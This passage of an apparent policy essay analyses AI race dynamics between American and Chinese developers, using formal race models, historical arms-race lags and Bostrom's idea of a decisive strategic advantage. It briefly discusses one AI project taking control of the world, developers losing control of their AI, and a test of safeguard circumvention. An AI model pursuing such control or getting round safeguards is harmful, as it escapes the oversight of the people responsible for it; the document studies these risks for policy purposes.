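More importantly, one law can cover both companies. Suppose the lead is only 0.05 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader can maintain a safety of only 0.1. If the law requires every company to have a safety of at least 0.8, the follower can't go below that, and the leader can maintain 0.85. If the government can enforce the rule, a small lead is no longer a serious problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also notes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult across borders.

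Domestic rivals can still hide what they are building, as the 16 days between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed. The two companies have promised to give evaluators inside access. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden models suggests that this promise could make restraint easier, provided the evaluators can warn a rival when a company speeds up.

A foreign company isn't necessarily hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany. By the same reasoning, an American leader has less to fear from Mistral than from an equally capable company in China, even though both are beyond the reach of American safety law. Chinese companies may want only profits and reputation, but their government can direct them and use their models.

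Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, argues that they are also less careful. It says that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests after a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures mostly concern misuse, so they are weaker evidence about the danger in most of the race models, which is that developers lose control of their own AI.

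An American company can't sue a Chinese one for breaking an agreement to slow down, so each side would need a reason to keep its word. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one possible arrangement, in which the follower gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This resembles the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Whether it works depends partly on how far ahead the leader is. It would be awkward to arrange while the United States is trying to keep its chips and models away from China.

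**An open-weight developer** may not be trying to beat anyone, but once it publishes the weights, the leader has to consider everyone who downloads them. If 1,000 groups use a model and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster with it, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. If the model is dangerous enough, it doesn't help much that most users are careful, because a single careless or malicious group can cause a disaster.

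If the follower releases an open-weight model, outsiders can test it on their own computers, so the leader doesn't have to guess how capable the released version is. Defenders can use it too. But nobody can negotiate with thousands of unknown users, so any agreement has to come before the release, when it involves only a few companies.

**A secret state programme** is the hardest follower to plan for, because the leader has to act on an estimate of its progress. In 1957 the US Air Force privately thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and Soviet boasting encouraged this fear. The United States built up its own missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

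The same thing had happened with the atomic bomb. American scientists worked quickly partly because they thought Germany might build one first, and they went ahead with the first test even though some still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, which assumes that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, also predicts that a democracy will take fewer precautions when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy. If so, a leader may cut corners merely because it suspects that a secret, reckless programme exists. No government is known to be building a frontier model of its own, and the chips and staff would be hard to hide, so for now the suspicion may be more dangerous than any actual programme.

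### How long would a lead have to be to decide anything?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to take control of the world, a lead he called a decisive strategic advantage. He compared the lags in earlier technology races with the time an AI might take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days or weeks, a developer a few months ahead will finish it before anyone else begins. If it takes decades, several developers will go through it at the same time.

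These are the lags for some of the technologies he considered, by the dates of the first tests and flights:

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb, any design | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 |
| Hydrogen bomb, similar design | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 37 |
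| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 |

The lag depends on what counts as matching the leader, as it does with AI models. The first Soviet cosmonaut orbited the Earth, while the first American in space went up and came straight back down. The Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953 was much weaker than the American one and worked differently.

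The gaps in AI are within the range of these lags, and none of the leads in the table gave one country control of the world. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years but didn't stop the Soviet Union from building one. Spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two, according to a study Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, so the lag might otherwise have been five or six years.

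AI could still differ from the atomic bomb, because a bomb doesn't help its owner invent the next weapon. If AI makes a leader's research 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a leader nine months ahead could do research that would previously have taken it about 17 months before a follower reached the point where the leader started. That would lengthen the lead considerably, but the follower would still be building capable models of its own. AI would probably have to speed up research far more than that for a nine-month lead to decide everything.

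A much shorter lead could decide something narrower, such as whether one side can break into the other's computer networks. Anthropic claims that a government could put a new AI capability to military use within weeks. If so, it would be dangerous for a hostile government to lead by even ten weeks, the gap between American rivals, and the damage it did could outlast its lead.

### Does America fear the follower it actually has?

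No one knows how long a lead must be to be decisive, so governments have to choose one they are comfortable with. Qian argues that Americans base this choice mostly on how threatened they feel and little on measured lags. Even though the ECI shows China well behind, people in Washington keep citing Chinese strengths as reasons not to regulate American companies, a habit Qian calls the "but China" bundle.

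Some of these strengths don't help much at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace missing chips. Several famous researchers have returned to lead Chinese laboratories, but 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

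Others treat China's success in selling AI or spreading it through the economy as proof that a slowdown would let China win. Qian thinks people believe such claims because they are already anxious about losing. This explanation is harder to test than the facts about electricity and researchers because it rests partly on conversations during a trip to Washington.

The reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 supports Qian's argument. Six days after Moonshot announced the model, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, to the surprise of many in Washington. One widely used index did put K3 only about six weeks behind, but the ECI put it at about five months. (The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which belongs to Alibaba, one of the companies whose new models it discussed.)

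Talk of a race may also help create one. Fernández Domingos and Han cite Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) among work warning that race rhetoric can undermine cooperation on responsible development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when racing and pacing are both stable, a company that becomes sure its rival will race should race too.

Those who want a longer lead can reply that China doesn't have to be ahead, or even level, to be dangerous. Anthropic points out that the Chinese government already uses AI for censorship and surveillance, and that its army buys commercial AI systems. It expects a close race to lead companies on both sides to release models with less testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate them. In the Δ/e formula, a smaller lead means less safety at any given level of enmity, which supports part of this argument.

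Anthropic and Qian could both be right, because Qian mostly disputes how close China is, while Anthropic is mostly concerned with what would happen if China caught up. Someone could accept the measured lag of five to nine months and still think it too short, but it would help if they explained what a longer lead is for. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) questions the assumption that a country becomes more secure by racing ahead without safety measures. A longer lead makes the leader safer from its rival, but it reduces the risk from the leader's own mistakes only if the leader uses the extra time to be more careful.

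The follower's fear matters too. Measures that would lengthen America's lead, such as chip controls, are also likely to make the Chinese government more afraid of an American victory. Suppose they increase the lead, Δ, from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise the follower's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The level of safety the leader can maintain then falls from 0.5 to 0.375. It would stay at 0.5 if enmity rose only to 0.6.

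Anthropic expects the opposite effect, arguing that China will be more willing to cooperate on safety if it is far behind. That is possible, especially if the leader offers something in return, as in Stafford and Trager's arrangement. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead helps only if it grows by a larger proportion than the follower's enmity does. American policymakers have paid far more attention to measuring the lead than to measuring the enmity.
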